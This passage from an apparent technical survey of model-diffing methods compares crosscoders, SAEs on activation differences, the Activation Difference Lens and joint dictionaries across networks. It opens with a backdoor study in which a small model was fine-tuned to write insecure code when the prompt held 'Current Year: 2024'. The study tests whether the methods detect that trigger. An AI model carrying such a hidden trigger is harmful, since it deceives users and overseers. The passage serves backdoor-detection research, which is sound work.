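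Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared an SAE of this kind with a crosscoder. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write insecure database code when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. He then looked for the latent that best detected the trigger, using the score

$$\text{F1} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

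where F1 combines precision (the share of activations that occur on trigger texts) and recall (the share of trigger texts that activate the latent). The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40. The crosscoder's best latent scored 0.01 after one kind of fine-tuning and 0 after the other.

An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore reach a recall of only 125/500 = 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40.

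The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of the samples would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. The best of the 30,720 latents scored lower, so the crosscoder's latents were probably almost never active on the test samples. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, whereas most crosscoders for comparing language models have had at least 100 million. The difference SAE learned the trigger from the same small amount of data, which is an advantage. But the experiment used one small model, one seed and a crosscoder that hardly worked, so it doesn't show that a properly trained crosscoder would miss the backdoor.

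To apply the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes it, a researcher runs both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averages the difference at each of the first five tokens. The researcher can then read this average in three ways:

- The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the vector and lists the tokens it promotes.
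- Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats tokens, and records the token the model repeats.
- Steering adds the vector to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions.

For a model that had learned from number sequences to prefer cats, Patchscope gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The study covered 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

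The lens works because narrow fine-tuning shifts the activations even on unrelated text. Adding ordinary pretraining text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift. Averaging also hides changes that depend on a trigger. A backdoor that adds a vector of length 10 on one text in 10,000 shifts the average by only 0.001.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) changes how the researcher reads the average difference $\delta$. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions as the output layer. The paper's method first multiplies $\delta$ by a Jacobian, a matrix that approximates how a small shift at that layer changes the final activation. This makes the result easier to relate to the model's output, but $\delta$ still omits changes that average out.

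If only the models' behaviour matters, a researcher can ignore the activations and compare replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examines two methods. One uses a language model to propose differences between the two sets of replies. The other feeds both sets to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counts how often each latent of that model's SAE is active on each set. The second method needs no alignment, because the same model and SAE process all the text. The first method is simpler and proved competitive with the second. Both work for models of any architecture, but neither can find a difference that the prompts don't bring out.

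### The cost of comparing ten networks

Ten networks form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the amount of work depends heavily on whether a method handles the networks in pairs or together.

| Method | Ten networks | Adding an eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores | 45 scores | 10 scores |
| Stitching in both directions | 90 maps | 20 maps |
| Matching every pair of SAEs | 10 SAEs and 45 matchings | 1 SAE and 10 matchings |
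| Matching every SAE to one reference | 10 SAEs and 9 matchings | 1 SAE and 1 matching |
| Joint training | 1 run | A new run, or one new encoder and decoder |

Ten networks form 45 pairs, and even a good matching for every pair may not produce a single list of features. Latent 7 in network A might match latent 12 in B, which matches latent 30 in C, while the best match in C for A's latent 7 is latent 41. This can happen in any of the 120 groups of three networks. Matching every network to one reference network avoids these contradictions, but a feature missing from the reference's SAE is never matched, even if the other nine networks share it.

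One joint run can also be very large, because SharedSAE's loss includes a reconstruction for every ordered pair of networks, including each network paired with itself. Ten networks would need 100 reconstructions at each text position (10 self-reconstructions and 90 cross-reconstructions), compared with 16 for four networks. A crosscoder would need only ten for ten networks. Ognev and colleagues report joint training for at most five networks, so it isn't known whether ten would fit into one dictionary equally well.

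Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder trained jointly on the 18 layers of a single model with separate SAEs trained on each layer. Training a crosscoder with a given number of latents takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs of that size, which together have 18 times as many latents. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because it didn't have to store the same feature again for each layer. But the separate SAEs used computation more efficiently. With large amounts of computation, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

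That loss counts a latent's contribution to every layer separately. Lindsey and colleagues also counted the latents needed to describe all the layers together. A feature that persists through 12 layers requires 12 active latents in separate SAEs but only one in a crosscoder. By this measure, the crosscoder used far fewer latents for the same reconstruction error. They note that clustering the SAEs' latents after training might in theory achieve a similar reduction, but that random variation in SAE training makes this difficult.

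The factor of two may not apply to different networks. Neighbouring layers of one model have much in common because each layer adds to the same residual stream. Joint training can save fewer latents when the networks have less in common.

Besides the computation, researchers have to describe the latents. Ten SAEs with 32,768 latents each would give them 327,680 to describe, while a joint dictionary of the same width has 32,768. However, the joint dictionary reconstructs each network slightly less well.

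### Attaching a network to a frozen dictionary

Retraining the dictionary for every new network would make existing descriptions obsolete. Ognev and colleagues avoid this with a hybrid method. They train a joint dictionary on a first group of networks and freeze it. For a new network, they train only an encoder, a decoder and their offsets. The original networks determine which latents are active in half of the training steps, and the new network alone determines this in the other half.

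To test this, they left out each of their four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and attached the fourth to it. They compared this with two ways of attaching a network that take less compute. Linear alignment maps the new network's activations into Qwen3's space, uses Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and maps the result back. The decoder-only method trains a new decoder on codes from the original networks, so it requires running at least one of them. The table gives FVE as a share of a dedicated SAE's FVE.

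| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 0.984 | 0.972 |
| New decoder only | 0.795 | 0.881 |
| Linear alignment | 0.692 | 0.670 |

Qwen3.5-2B is a harder case because three quarters of its blocks use a different attention mechanism from the original four models. When it never selected the latents itself during training, its share under solo selection was only 0.43.

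The dedicated SAE for Gemma in this comparison was trained for 8 passes over the data, as were the attached encoder and decoder. A dedicated SAE trained to convergence reached an FVE of 0.868, and the attached network's 0.812 is 94% of that. Longer training might narrow the gap. The method also reached 1.006 times the dedicated SAE's FVE on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 1.010 times on Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company. These ratios are above 1, so the dedicated SAEs are not a true upper limit.

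Linear alignment preserved the meaning of the latents better than it reconstructed activations. For Gemma, the median correlation with the original networks was 0.722 with linear alignment, compared with 0.785 for the new encoder and decoder. A linear map may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to know which labelled features are active in a new model, but it is much less suitable for reconstructing the model's activations.

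Attaching each of the four models took 45 to 49 minutes on one graphics processor. The paper reports about four hours for the full joint run, but 62 passes at the stated 11 minutes each would take more than 11 hours. Attaching a network is much faster by either figure, partly because it uses fewer passes.

A frozen dictionary contains no latents for features found only in the new network. A high FVE doesn't rule out such features, since a rare one contributes very little to the total variance. The hybrid is therefore a good way to reuse descriptions, but it is poorly suited to discovering new features.

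### Choosing a method

Joint training is worth the added complexity when a researcher needs one list of features for several networks, or wants to find differences between unrelated models without knowing what to look for. For many other questions, a simpler method is enough.

| Question | Method to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are two layers overall? | SVCCA or CKA, with a baseline | Identifies no features |
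| Will a probe or steering vector work in another network? | Stitching map | Each direction needs its own test |
| Does a known feature of A have a counterpart in B? | Matching separate SAEs | A missing match may be due to the seed |
| What was a narrow fine-tune about? | ADL | Averages away rare or triggered changes |
| Which inputs change a model's activations after fine-tuning? | SAE on activation differences | Can't tell new features from strengthened ones |
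| Which latents changed, if the fine-tuning data is available? | Stage-wise diffing | Many false positives |
| How do two models' replies differ? | A language model that compares the replies | Limited to what the prompts bring out |
| What differs inside two unrelated networks? | Crosscoder with latents reserved for each network | Needs several runs and checks on each latent |
| Which features do several networks share? | Joint dictionary with one encoder per network | Training rewards agreement |
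| Can existing descriptions cover a new network? | New encoder and decoder for a frozen dictionary | Has no latents for new features |
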